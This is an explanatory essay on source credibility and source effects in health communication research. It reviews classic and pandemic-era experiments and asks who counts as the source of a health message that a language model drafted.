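# Source credibility and source effects in health communication, and how they apply to AI-generated messages

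## What is a source effect?

People judge a message partly by who they think sent it. Researchers in psychology and communication call it a source effect when the perceived sender changes how an audience judges a message or acts on it, while the content stays the same. For example, people may judge the same paragraph about taking a blood pressure tablet every morning quite differently if it is attributed to a doctor, a friend or a machine.

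Large language models made machines plausible authors of medical text. These are AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text and that write new text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them, so patients and health agencies can now get fluent medical prose that no person wrote. Findings about human sources go back three-quarters of a century, and judging whether they apply to AI-generated prose takes some familiarity with them.

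In this research, the source is whoever or whatever the audience thinks a message comes from, which may not be whoever wrote it. If a freelance copywriter drafts a leaflet and a hospital prints its crest on top, most readers will treat the hospital as the source.

### The standard experiment

To isolate a source effect, researchers write one text, make copies that differ only in the name attached, and give each participant a copy at random. All participants then answer the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, health and prior opinion, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the name. Experiments on AI labels work the same way. Some readers see a paragraph on vaccination labeled as written by AI, and others see the identical paragraph with a doctor's name or no name.

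The conclusions researchers can draw from such an experiment depend on the comparison group and on what they measure. If readers prefer the doctor's version to the AI version, the doctor's name may have raised their opinion or the AI label may have lowered it. Researchers need a third group that sees no name to separate these effects. They can ask readers how credible the source or the message seems, or how persuasive they think the message is (perceived message effectiveness). They can also measure readers' own beliefs before and after reading. A reader may well rate a text as less trustworthy and still move as far toward its conclusion as other readers do.

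Researchers usually report the size of the difference as Cohen's d, after the statistician Jacob Cohen:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average, and "pooled" means that it combines the spread of both groups. If readers of the doctor's version rate a text 5.3 on average on a seven-point scale, readers of the AI version rate it 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. At d = 0.2, a randomly chosen member of the higher group outscores a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. At d = 0.8, the figure is about 71. Because d has no units, a meta-analysis, which statistically combines many studies, can average it across experiments that used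 different scales.

### Hovland and Weiss's experiment

Most later work is modeled on a Yale experiment that Hovland and Weiss (1951) reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They started from a wartime finding that soldiers who thought an Army film was propaganda changed their opinions less than soldiers who thought it was informational. The perceived source might explain the difference, but so might the soldiers themselves, since people who suspect propaganda everywhere may be hard to persuade of anything. To separate these explanations, the experimenters assigned the source themselves.

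They chose four then-current controversies, including whether pharmacies should continue to sell antihistamines without a prescription. For each topic they wrote an affirmative and a negative article from essentially the same facts, and for each article they chose one source that students would trust and one that they would not. Each student read a booklet of four articles, two attributed to trusted sources and two to distrusted ones, with the source named at the end of each article.

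The students were undergraduates in a history course. They first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which included the key questions and asked them to rate a long list of sources. Five days later, Hovland appeared as a guest lecturer and asked them to read some recent press articles. They answered the opinion questions again straight afterwards and once more, without warning, four weeks later. Of the 223 students who took some part, only 61 attended all three sessions, and the main analysis uses their 244 readings.

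The ratings confirmed that the sources differed as the experimenters intended. In the table below, "net change" is the percentage of readings after which a student had moved toward the article's position, minus the percentage after which a student had moved away. The four-week figures are the immediate shift plus the later one.

| Topic | Trusted source (share of students calling it trustworthy) | Distrusted source (share calling it trustworthy) | Net change at once: trusted / distrusted | Net change at four weeks: trusted / distrusted |
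|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines without prescription | A medical journal (95%) | A mass-circulation pictorial magazine (6%) | 23% / 13% | 16% / 20% |
| Feasibility of atomic submarines | The physicist Robert Oppenheimer (94%) | *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper (1%) | 36% / 0% | 20% / 14% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | A government planning bulletin (81%) | A right-wing columnist (17%) | 23% / −4% | 11% / 12% |
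| Future of movie theaters | *Fortune* magazine (89%) | A movie-gossip columnist (21%) | 13% / 17% | 3% / 10% |
| All topics | | | 23.0% / 6.6% | 12.3% / 14.0% |

Right after reading, trusted sources produced more than three times as much net opinion change as distrusted ones. Among students who had not already held the article's position, 50% thought the facts justified its conclusion when it carried a trusted source's name, against 37% when it carried a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's position as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it." Students learned about as much from either kind of source, averaging 3.36 right answers on a four-question quiz after trusted sources and 3.26 after distrusted ones.

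The results varied by topic. On movie theaters, the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*. On antihistamines, the topic closest to health communication, the net opinion change was 7 of 31 readings for the trusted source and 4 of 30 for the distrusted one, a difference far too small to support a claim about medicine by itself. The study also had no unsigned articles, and Hovland and Weiss acknowledged that without a neutral baseline they could not say whether trusted names had increased persuasion or distrusted ones had reduced it.

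Later evidence suggests that source effects come mainly from less credible sources making a message less persuasive. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled experiments that included unsigned messages and found that a credible source made a message no more persuasive than no source at all. They presume that readers give an unsigned text the benefit of the doubt. If so, naming a credible source mostly preserves the trust readers would have given anyway, while naming a less credible one reduces it. This matters for AI labels because the practical choice is often between labeling a message and naming no source.

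### The sleeper effect

By the fourth week, messages from trusted sources had lost about half of their initial effect on opinion, messages from distrusted sources had become more persuasive, and the two were almost equal. Psychologists call it the sleeper effect when a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time.

The first explanation was that people remember the claim but forget who made it. The Yale data did not fit this very well. After four weeks, 55% of the students who had read a distrusted source arguing against their own view could still name the source. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people stop spontaneously connecting the claim with the source, even if they can name the source when asked. Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues later ran 17 experiments and refined this explanation. They proposed that the message and the warning about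 its source act like two opposed messages that fade at different speeds, and that the warning fades faster when it comes after the message.

Many attempts to reproduce the sleeper effect failed, and some reviewers in the 1970s concluded that it was too unreliable to be worth pursuing. Kumkale and Albarracín gathered 72 data sets from 24 reports. In each, researchers had measured persuasion at least twice after people received a message with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy author or a note calling the message false. Persuasion from credible sources decayed over time (d = −0.21). Persuasion in the discounted groups rose slightly (d = 0.08), but the attitudes of people who had read no message shifted by the same amount. On average, the gap between credible and discounted messages closes mainly because the credible source loses its advantage, which is called a "relative" sleeper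 effect. In an "absolute" sleeper effect, the discounted message becomes more persuasive over time, by more than the shift among people who read no message.

An absolute effect did appear when the reason for doubt came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about the content. In those cases, persuasion grew by d = 0.25. Readers counted as able or motivated when the experimenters had repeated the message, when the topic affected them personally, or when they already knew something about it. When the reason for doubt came first, persuasion did not grow under any of these conditions. The proposed explanation is that readers must absorb the arguments before they learn of a reason to reject them. The doubt must also be strong enough to cancel the arguments at first, so that persuasion has room to grow later. In the 11 data sets that recorded memory for the reason for doubt,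 the sleeper effect was larger when memory was worse.

I would be cautious about expecting much of this growth from an AI disclosure at the foot of a health leaflet that someone with the illness reads carefully. The growth was clear for notes declaring a message false (d = 0.22), which always came at the end. It was close to nil for sources of low credibility (d = 0.02), and even when the source's name came last it reached only 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero. The data sets were mostly American, 88% used university students, and only 3% dealt with health or biology.

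### What makes a source credible

Hovland and Weiss asked students only how trustworthy each source was, but a medical journal and a picture magazine differ in more than honesty. Researchers now usually divide source credibility, the audience's judgement that a source is believable, into three parts. Expertise, or competence, is how able the audience thinks the source is to know the truth. Trustworthiness is how willing they think it is to say what it believes to be true. Goodwill is how much they think it cares about their interests. These parts echo Aristotle's account of a speaker's character in the *Rhetoric*.

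*Source Credibility Measures* (McCroskey and Teven, 1999) is a widely used scale. It has 18 pairs of opposites, six for each part of credibility, and respondents rate the source from 1 to 7 between the opposites in each pair.

| Part | Sample pairs |
|---|---|
| Competence | Inexpert / Expert; Untrained / Trained; Informed / Uninformed |
| Trustworthiness | Honest / Dishonest; Phony / Genuine; Unethical / Ethical |
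| Goodwill | Cares about me / Doesn't care about me; Self-centered / Not self-centered; Has my interests at heart / Doesn't have my interests at heart |

Each part gets its own score, and McCroskey and Teven instruct users not to add the three into one total. The scores do correlate, since people who find a doctor competent tend to find the same doctor honest, but a source can score high on one part and low on another. For example, a drug company's chief chemist may seem expert but self-interested. The wording also shows that the scale was designed for human sources. The printed form asks about the respondent's manager, and items such as "phony" and "cares about me" are odd to ask about software.

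Expertise and trustworthiness can interact in ways that a single credibility score would hide. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports five experiments in which people judged the value of used cars from the book price, from estimates by people who had examined the car, or from both. The examiners varied in mechanical skill, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. An examiner's friendship with the buyer or seller affected judgements more when the examiner was more skilled. One explanation is that the judgement works like a weighted average, in which the judge gives a skilled examiner's estimate more weight and corrects it for any friendship. Suppose a seller's friend values a car at $5,000 and the judge, allowing for the friendship, treats this as $4,600. If the friend knows little about engines and the estimate has a weight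 of 0.2, the correction lowers the final figure by $80. If the friend is a mechanic and the weight is 0.6, it lowers the figure by $240. Because an audience gives an expert's claims more weight, it also has more reason to adjust for the expert's interests.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave a fuller account of that adjustment in 1978. They proposed that audiences try to explain why a speaker takes a position. The best explanation may be that the position is true, but the audience may know of another reason the speaker would take it. If the speaker's background has given them a one-sided picture of the facts, the audience suspects knowledge bias. If the speaker knows better but has a reason to shade the truth, such as an employer to please or a hostile crowd to placate, the audience suspects reporting bias. A surgeon who recommends surgery may be sincere but have seen mostly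 the patients for whom it worked, whereas a sales representative who recommends the same operation may be trying to please an employer.

If this account is right, a speaker who argues against their expected bias should be more persuasive, because the audience can no longer explain the message by that bias. In experiments by Eagly and her colleagues, people learned something about a speaker that led them to expect a certain position, then read a message that matched or contradicted that expectation. Messages that contradicted it were more persuasive. A tobacco executive who warns about smoking is more persuasive for the same reason. This reasoning depends on the speaker having a past and motives that an audience can guess at, and it is unclear what readers substitute for these when the speaker is a language model.

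### Shortcut, argument or bias

How much attention people pay to a source when they also have arguments to consider is a separate question. For a long time, persuasion researchers listed the features of communicators, messages and audiences that affected persuasion. According to Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), the field later turned to the underlying mental processes, and two theories came to dominate. Both are dual-process models, in which people either weigh arguments carefully or rely on something quicker, such as who is speaking.

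In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, "elaboration" means careful thought about the issue. People who are able and motivated to think follow a central route, where the quality of the arguments decides whether they change their minds. People who are distracted, uninterested or unable to follow the arguments take a peripheral route and rely on other cues. Attitudes that come from careful thought last longer. Chaiken's (1980) heuristic-systematic model calls the careful mode systematic and the quick one heuristic, because the quick mode applies simple rules such as "experts are usually right". The model assumes that people think only as much as they need to feel confident enough. It also allows both modes to run at once, so a reader can find the arguments sound and still be put off by the author. Petty and Cacioppo's model at first treated the two routes as a trade-off,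 but later versions allow them to coexist.

Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman gave the classic demonstration in 1981. Students heard a proposal for a compulsory final exam at their university, either the next year, when it would affect them, or in ten years, when it would not. The proposal came from a high-school class or an expert commission on higher education, and its arguments were strong or weak. The source mattered most when the exam was ten years away, and the strength of the arguments mattered most when the students would have to take it themselves.

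One might conclude that patients with a serious diagnosis will ignore bylines. That goes too far, because in the elaboration likelihood model a source can do several jobs, and careful readers do not escape all of them:

- For a reader who is skimming, the source works as a shortcut. "A doctor wrote this" settles the matter, and the arguments hardly count.
- For a reader who is thinking hard, facts about the source can themselves be an argument. A nurse's statement that she has had the vaccine is evidence about what informed people choose.
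- The source can also bias how a careful reader takes the arguments. Faced with a study of uncertain quality, a reader who trusts the author thinks of reasons to accept it and a reader who distrusts the author thinks of reasons to doubt it.

In experiments with people who were thinking carefully, the effect of the source depended on when participants learned who it was. Learning this before reading biased their thoughts for or against the message, while learning it afterwards mainly changed how confident they were in thoughts they had already had. A label above a health text may therefore have a different effect from the same label below it.

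Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects by Christopher Carpenter broadly supported the model's central prediction about argument quality. Critics say the model is hard to disprove because it lets the same feature act as a shortcut, an argument or a bias. I think that complaint has some force, since the model can accommodate almost any result unless researchers measure how hard people were thinking. The main rival, Kruglanski and Thompson's "unimodel", has only one process, in which people treat both source and arguments as evidence. On this view, the source seems to belong to lazy thinking only because experimenters usually present it in a few easy words and the arguments in several hard paragraphs. An AI label is also very short and easy to process.

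### How large source effects are, and when credibility fails

*Source effects in communication and persuasion research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993), a meta-analysis of experiments that varied the source, is often used as a benchmark by later researchers. On average, the source accounted for 9% of the variance in persuasion, meaning the differences between participants' scores. In comparisons of experts with non-experts, it accounted for 16%. With two equal groups, these percentages correspond to a d of about 0.6 and 0.9, respectively, so the effects look substantial.

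The classic estimates of source effects are almost certainly too high. The 9% is an average "among studies reporting significant findings", and leaving out the null results raises it. Small samples inflate the estimates further. An experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.2, and a smaller one will usually reach significance only when chance has inflated the difference. The sleeper-effect experiments had a median of 27 people in each discounted group. A modern experiment with several thousand participants that finds d = 0.2 for an AI label has therefore not necessarily found a weaker effect than the classic experiments did.

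According to the review *Mediating Processes for Source Credibility Effects in Advertising*, higher source credibility made attitudes more favorable in some experiments, had no effect in others and occasionally made them less favorable, because credibility works through several distinct processes. Its effect depends partly on whether readers rely on the source. The trade-off between source and argument that dual-process models predict appears only among people who have no prior attitude and cannot form one from the message, and the source's influence on them fades quickly.

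The effect of a credible source also depends on what the audience already thinks. In *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) ran two experiments in which a highly credible source helped, hurt or made no difference, depending on people's initial opinions. They proposed that people are persuaded largely by the thoughts they have while reading. Readers who disagree with a message raise fewer objections when the source is credible, so credibility helps persuade them. Readers who already agree have few objections to begin with, and they may think of more supporting arguments themselves when the source seems less credible.

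People's own behavior can also reverse the usual advantage of credible sources. Dholakia and Sternthal (1977), in *Highly Credible Sources*, found that a less credible source produced more favorable attitudes when people could judge by their own actions. They drew on self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from what they do. Someone who goes along with an expert can attribute that to the expert's credibility, but someone who goes along with an unimpressive stranger is more likely to conclude that they believed in what they were doing.

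## What did health communication research find about sources before language models?

Health is an unusual case for source effects because people can rarely check health claims for themselves. Someone can test a restaurant review by eating there, but someone who takes a daily tablet to prevent a stroke will never know whether it prevented one, since most people who take it would not have had a stroke anyway. Health care providers also usually know much more about health care than consumers do (Scott, Scott and Auld, 2005, *Consumer access to health information on the internet*).

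The stakes in health are also high, which should make people read more carefully and rely less on the source, according to dual-process models. Some evidence supports this. *Health Information, Credibility, Homophily, and Influence via the Internet* (Wang, Walther and colleagues, 2008) cites a 2002 comparison in which people judging health websites paid more attention to the information than people judging finance, travel or shopping sites did. But a frightened patient may be highly motivated and still unable to tell a good drug trial from a bad one. For that patient, the fact that a cancer specialist wrote the page is some of the best evidence available.

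Before language models, much of the research compared different kinds of senders, such as a government agency, the patient's own doctor, another patient or a website with no clear owner. An oncologist knows more about chemotherapy than a fellow patient does, but the fellow patient knows what it feels like and has no financial interest in the treatment.

### Experts or people like the audience

HIV prevention was a good area for comparing sources because organizers chose very different people to deliver the programs. *Applying Behavioural Insights to HIV Prevention and Management*, a review of the field, found 31 prevention studies that relied on the choice of messenger. In El Salvador, peers encouraged crack users to take an HIV test. In Malawi, nurses offered tests in people's homes.

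A 2006 meta-analysis by Marta Durantini, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues found that HIV-prevention programs led by experts changed behavior more than those led by lay members of the community. Programs also did better when their leaders resembled the participants in background or behavior. The choice of messenger mattered most for groups with little social power. One person can offer both expertise and similarity, such as a nurse from the same neighborhood. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because the programs differed in many ways. Those that could afford experts, for example, may also have had longer sessions or better materials.

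Other reviews are less positive about peers. *Peer Education and Peer Counselling for Health and Well-Being* reports that an early review of HIV programs for young people found that peers made messages easier to reach and accept but did not guarantee a change in behavior. *A synthesis of meta-analytic evidence of behavioral interventions to reduce HIV/STIs* lists a 2012 meta-analysis of programs for China's internal migrants in which peer delivery made no significant difference.

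Wang and colleagues studied how people judge health advice from different online sources. They recruited 97 adults, about half of them parents of university students and half people who had recently posted in online cancer groups. Each participant saw one page of advice, presented either as a tip on a government cancer website or as a message from a member of a cancer discussion group. The advice was about either nausea from chemotherapy (try sleeping in a bean bag chair) or feelings of inadequacy when a relative has late-stage cancer. Participants rated how credible the information was, how good the advice was, how similar the source was to them ("thinks like me") and how likely they would be to recommend the advice to someone in that situation.

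Perceived similarity strongly predicted credibility. People who rated the source one standard deviation more similar to themselves rated its information 0.76 standard deviations more credible for the website and 0.80 for the discussion group. Once the researchers took similarity into account, credibility still predicted people's opinion of the advice for the discussion group but not for the website. Wang and colleagues concluded that online health advice from "similar others" is more powerful than advice from experts.

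The study does not support a conclusion that strong. Its two analyses included 39 and 34 people, and the researchers did not assign similarity at random, so people who liked the advice may have decided afterwards that its author thought like them. The scales also overlap, because one asked whether the information was accurate and another whether what the source said was true. Finally, the study measured stated willingness to pass on a tip, whereas Durantini and her colleagues looked at changes in risky behavior. A source that sounds like its audience may win approval for a tip without changing people's habits.

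### Doctors on video

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test health messengers on a scale that earlier studies never approached. Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity*, recruited Black and White American adults without a college degree, of whom 18,223 finished the survey. Four in five watched three short videos in which physicians explained COVID-19 symptoms, the spread of the virus and social distancing. The rest watched physicians talk about exercise, sugar and sleep. The researchers then measured several outcomes:

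| Outcome | Other health videos | COVID-19 videos | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on ten points about symptoms and prevention | 2.41 | 2.14 | Knowledge |
| Links to further information requested, out of five | 1.60 | 1.69 | Observed choice |
| Price people would pay for good masks | $14.07 | $14.58 | Observed choice |
| Neglect of four safety habits a few days later (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.45 (not significant) | Self-reported behavior |

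Participants had a reason to state their true price for masks rather than give a polite answer, because each entered a draw for either masks or a gift card, and a randomly drawn price decided which one a winner received. The effect on knowledge was clear, and the effects on the other outcomes were small. Torres and colleagues report a significant gain in self-reported behavior, but their estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.08). Only about a third of participants answered the follow-up survey.

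Physicians appeared in both sets of videos, so the trial shows the effect of the COVID-19 content but cannot show what a physician adds compared with another speaker. The trial also varied the physician's race, which made no difference to knowledge or behavior among Black or White viewers. An earlier trial by the same team, led by Marcella Alsan, had found that matching the physician's race to the viewer's did affect behavior, so the value of matching remains uncertain.

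After the survey, the team tested the videos on Facebook. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, randomly assigned 820 counties in 13 states to a heavy or light advertising campaign. In 20-second clips, doctors and nurses urged people to stay home for the holidays. The ads ran in three-quarters of zip codes in the heavy counties and a quarter in the light ones. They reached about 12 million users before Thanksgiving 2020 and 23 million before Christmas.

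The study measured actual travel and infections. Phone location data showed that in the three days before each holiday, people in the heavy counties cut their travel relative to February 2020 by about one percentage point more than people in the light counties. The share of people who left home on the holiday did not change. In the two weeks starting five days after each holiday, health authorities recorded 3.5% fewer infections in zip codes that received the campaign than in those that did not (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.2%). The reduction after Thanksgiving alone was not statistically significant.

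These effects are modest, but only about one showing in eight held a user's attention for at least three seconds. A small change across millions of people can matter for an epidemic even if it would be hard to detect in a laboratory. Breza and colleagues did not test the same message with a different messenger, and they acknowledge that celebrities or local figures might have done better or worse. Their trial is good evidence that a campaign fronted by clinicians can work, but it provides little evidence of how much of the effect came from the messengers being clinicians.

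### Endorsements, guidance and information

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the source. It reports ten experiments conducted from 2020 to 2022 with 85,191 American respondents. Some experiments named a person or organization that endorsed the vaccine, while others gave official guidance, described a vaccine requirement or supplied facts about the disease. The experiments measured attitudes to masks and stated intentions to get vaccinated, but not whether people got vaccinated.

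The table gives the main effects in percentage points, compared with people who answered the same question without the added material.

| When and whom | Added material | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020, all adults | Vaccine endorsed by Donald Trump | −9.2 |
| October 2020, all adults | Vaccine endorsed by Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist | +5.5 |
| Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | Vaccine endorsed by Joe Biden | −9.7 |
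| Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | Vaccine endorsed by Barack Obama | −10.9 |
| June 2021, all adults | Note that the CDC, the US public health agency, recommended masks only for the unvaccinated | +6.0 |
| September 2021, all adults | Note that the CDC recommended masks for everyone | +1.5 |
| September 2021, unvaccinated adults | Details of how contagious the Delta variant was | −1.0 (not significant) |
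| October 2022, vaccinated adults without a booster | Warning of a winter surge and facts about boosters | +8.3 |
| October 2022, adults with vaccinated children who had no booster | The same warning and facts | +16.2 |
| October 2022, adults with unvaccinated children | The same warning and facts | +5.7 (not significant) |

Trump's endorsement lowered intentions among Democrats and raised them among strong Republicans. When the question named both Trump and Fauci, the negative effect disappeared. The endorsers in the two rounds also included the respondent's own physician, pharmacy, religious leaders and the basketball player LeBron James, but only Fauci's endorsement in October 2020 worked as intended across all audiences. By spring 2021 it no longer did, partly because the second round included only people who were still unvaccinated. However, Baxter-King and colleagues saw the same pattern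 when they compared similar people in both rounds. Trump had spent much of the time between the two surveys attacking Fauci. A source's credibility can change within months, even if the source's expertise does not.

Unlike Hovland and Weiss's study, these experiments included a baseline group that saw no source name. Their results fit the later finding that naming a source reduces persuasion more often than it increases it.

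Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that guidance and information are safer than endorsements, because when they worked they moved Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts. The finding about party is well supported, but the contrast between endorsement and guidance is less clear. The treatment in the mask experiments only added the words "Following CDC recommendations" to the front of one answer option, so any effect it had is a source effect by the usual definition. The practical lesson may be that agencies make better sources than politicians. The booster text also cited sources, opening with a warning from "doctors and researchers" and later citing the CDC, so its gain of 8.3 points came from facts and sources together.

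One experiment varied the source directly by asking unvaccinated adults to imagine that a friend, their doctor or the CDC was telling them about the Delta variant. The source made no detectable difference (P = 0.91). However, few of these people were open to persuasion by September 2021, and extra detail did not move them either, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a source effect.

Dividing these percentage-point effects by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer makes them comparable with the classic results. The CDC's six-point effect is a d of about 0.14, Trump's endorsement about −0.2 and the largest booster effect about 0.33. All are much smaller than the older benchmark of about 0.6, which is probably too high.

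### Few people checked who ran a website

Researchers in these experiments made sure that people saw the source, but readers on the open web had to notice it themselves. *How do consumers search for and appraise health information* (Eysenbach and Köhler, 2002) compared how people said they judged health websites with what they did. In focus groups in Heidelberg, Germany, 21 internet users said they looked mainly for the source, along with a professional design, a scientific or official touch, clear language and ease of use. One said, "I want to know where that information comes from."

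The researchers then watched 17 people, six of them from the focus groups, search for answers to health questions such as whether a traveler to Australia needs malaria tablets. The searchers took less than six minutes per question on average and failed to find a relevant page for only 7 of 136 questions. But none of them looked up who ran a site, and nobody clicked on the quality-certification logo that some pages carried. Afterwards, the researchers asked 12 of the searchers where each answer had come from. The searchers could name the website or the organization behind it for only 18 of 86 answers. In six cases, a person looking up German abortion law landed on an Austrian or Swiss site, and the person realized it in only three.

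The searchers knew they were being watched and had no personal stake in the answers, so patients worried about their own symptoms might look harder. Still, the gap between the focus groups and the screen recordings is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people say the source matters to them. It also limits what labeling experiments can show about everyday reading, since a label can work as intended only on readers who notice it.

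Readers who ignore a site's name may still react to how it looks. In an early survey of more than 2,500 people about website credibility, nearly half of the comments mentioned the site's visual design. Walther, Wang and Loh (2004), in *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility*, found that readers rated health information most credible on a ".org" site without advertising, followed closely by a ".com" site with advertising. Readers apparently expect advertisements on a company's site but not on a charity's.

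S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, turned such observations into a general theory. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, argues that the technology itself supplies cues to credibility, apart from the content and the author. The name stands for four kinds of feature:

- Modality is the form of the content, such as text, sound or video. Video may seem more trustworthy than text because it resembles the real world.
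- Agency is who or what appears to be the source. A "most e-mailed" list, for example, makes other readers the source and suggests that a story must be good if so many people chose it.
- Interactivity is how far users can act on the site and get a response. A chat window may suggest good service and, by extension, good information.
- Navigability is how the site helps people move through its content.

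In each case, a feature acts as a cue that brings a simple rule to mind, and that rule influences how people judge credibility. Careful readers can use these rules too.

Sundar acknowledges that the same feature can raise or lower credibility. An elaborate interface may impress one reader and strike another as flashy decoration on thin content. This makes the model more useful for generating hypotheses than for predicting results, a weakness it shares with the elaboration likelihood model.

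### Online messages with several sources

The agency feature matters most for AI, because it is often unclear who the source is on the internet. Sundar gives the example of a friend's e-mail that passes on a post from an online newsgroup. The member who posted it had read it on a newspaper's website, which had taken it from a wire service. Readers might see any of these as the source, and they may trust the friend much more than the stranger in the newsgroup.

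Sundar and Clifford Nass had already distinguished these layers in *Conceptualizing sources in online news* (2001). The first is whoever originally supplied the information. The second is a gatekeeper, such as an editor or newsreader, who chooses and presents it. Gnovis' *Are Online News Editors Devalued Despots?* explains their argument that gatekeepers can displace the original source in the audience's mind because they deal with the audience directly. Online, the technology can also seem to be the source, as when people say they got something "off the computer". Finally, the audience can be its own source, either collectively, through what other users choose, or individually, when a reader picks one headline from many.

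To find out whether these distinctions affect judgement, Sundar and Nass gave 48 people the same six news stories. They told some participants that news editors had selected the stories, others that the computer had, and others that other users of the service had. The remaining participants chose from a list of headlines and believed they had selected the stories themselves, though every headline led to the same article. Stories credited to other users got the best ratings. Participants liked them more and rated their quality higher than when they credited the selection to editors or themselves. Each group had only about 12 people, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the ratings did vary significantly with the supposed selector.

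Yifeng Hu and Sundar applied the idea to health in 2010. Their 555 participants read a health message that came originally from either a doctor or a layperson and reached them through a website, a bulletin board, a blog, a personal home page or simply "the Internet". People said that they were more likely to act on information from a website than on the same information from a blog or a personal home page. Readers' beliefs that a website checked its material more and had more complete information statistically accounted for the difference. The effect of the doctor or layperson on credibility depended on both the channel and the topic, but with 20 combinations and fewer than 30 people in each, that pattern needs replication. The simpler finding about intentions suggests that people may be less likely to act on a doctor's advice if it arrives through a channel where nobody seems to be checking.

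Before chatbots could write health advice, researchers had good reason to ask which layer of a source an audience was responding to, and they had already tested a machine as one of the layers. In Sundar and Nass's 2001 experiment, participants rated stories higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. Sundar attributed this to people expecting machines to be objective and free of ideology. He expected this to help with tasks such as selecting news, and thought a humanlike presence might do better where the content was social or emotional. His example was Ramona, an early online chatbot that was remarkably good at getting inexperienced users to trust it and talk about themselves. A cancer patient's question often calls for both facts about a treatment and reassurance about having it. But the computer in the experiment only chose the stories, so the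 results don't show how readers respond when a machine also writes them.

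## Who is the source of a message that a language model wrote?

Suppose a county health department wants parents to check whether their children have had both measles shots. A communications officer asks a commercial chatbot for a friendly 80-word post and pastes in a page from the national health agency. A staff nurse corrects a date in the draft and cuts a sentence. The department then publishes the post on social media under its own name.

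A newspaper story forwarded by a friend reaches the reader through several parties, but a reporter wrote it. No one person had that role for the measles post. The officer chose the purpose, the model generated most of the words, and the nurse decided which of them were fit to publish. In the typology from *Conceptualizing sources in online news*, the department is a gatekeeper, but the model is both the technology and the closest thing to an original supplier.

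At least eight parties could count as the source, and each part of source credibility means something different for each of them.

| Possible source | Expertise | Trustworthiness | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model | How often its medical statements are correct | Whether it gives the best-supported answer or the one the user seems to want | Unclear, since it may have no concern for anyone |
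| The company that developed it | Skill in building models, which is different from skill in medicine | Openness about the model's errors and training | Whether it puts users' health before sales |
| The officer who wrote the prompt | Knowledge of local clinics and parents | Whether the prompt asked for a fair account or a slanted one | Concern for families in the county |
| The nurse who edited the draft | Clinical training | Whether the nurse checked every claim | A professional duty to patients |
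| The health department | Its staff, data and experience of outbreaks | Its record of admitting mistakes and resisting political pressure | A duty to protect residents |
| The authors of the pasted page | Specialist knowledge of vaccines | Whether they reported the evidence fairly | A duty to the public at large |
| The authors of the training texts | Anything from pediatricians to cranks | Too many authors with too many motives to judge together | None toward these parents in particular |
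| A persona, such as an "AI nurse" | Borrowed from real nurses | No past conduct to judge | Suggested by its name and manner |

The nurse who checked the facts may be the best reason to believe the post, but parents see only the department's name. If the department adds a line saying that AI wrote the post, parents learn about the model and may think of the company behind it, but they still don't know that a nurse was involved. A persona such as an "AI nurse", a label that researchers have tested, has the opposite problem. It draws on the credibility of a profession that licenses and disciplines its members, but no nursing board can discipline a persona.

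Scholars disagree about which of these parties to call the source. Some treat the model as a tool, so the department remains the source. Others treat the model as a communicator in its own right. Still others say it depends on whom readers have in mind.

### The model as a tool

The tool view is stated most fully in work on AI-mediated communication. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) define this as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. Their examples range from autocorrect and Gmail's suggested replies to software that might one day conduct an online-dating conversation for its owner. They compare the arrangement to the principal-agent relationship in economics, in which one party delegates some authority to another. For example, a client who hires a lawyer to write a demand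 letter is still the one making the demand.

Hancock and colleagues distinguish magnitude, or how much of a message the AI changes, from autonomy, or how far the AI can act without the sender's supervision. The measles post is high on magnitude, because the model wrote nearly all of it, and low on autonomy, because a nurse had to approve it before it was published. A defender of the tool view can argue that autonomy determines who the source is. Voters hold politicians to speeches their staff wrote because the politicians chose to deliver them.

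The order of events also favors the tool view. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, a pair of experiments on vaping-prevention messages, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) describe how a person usually writes a prompt and sets parameters, such as the number of messages to produce, before the model generates any text. They expect readers to care who started this process. Readers might judge an AI-generated message differently if they thought the CDC had started it than if they thought an ordinary social media user or a foreign agent had. The model could be the same in all three cases, so any difference in judgement would have to come from readers' beliefs about who had used it.

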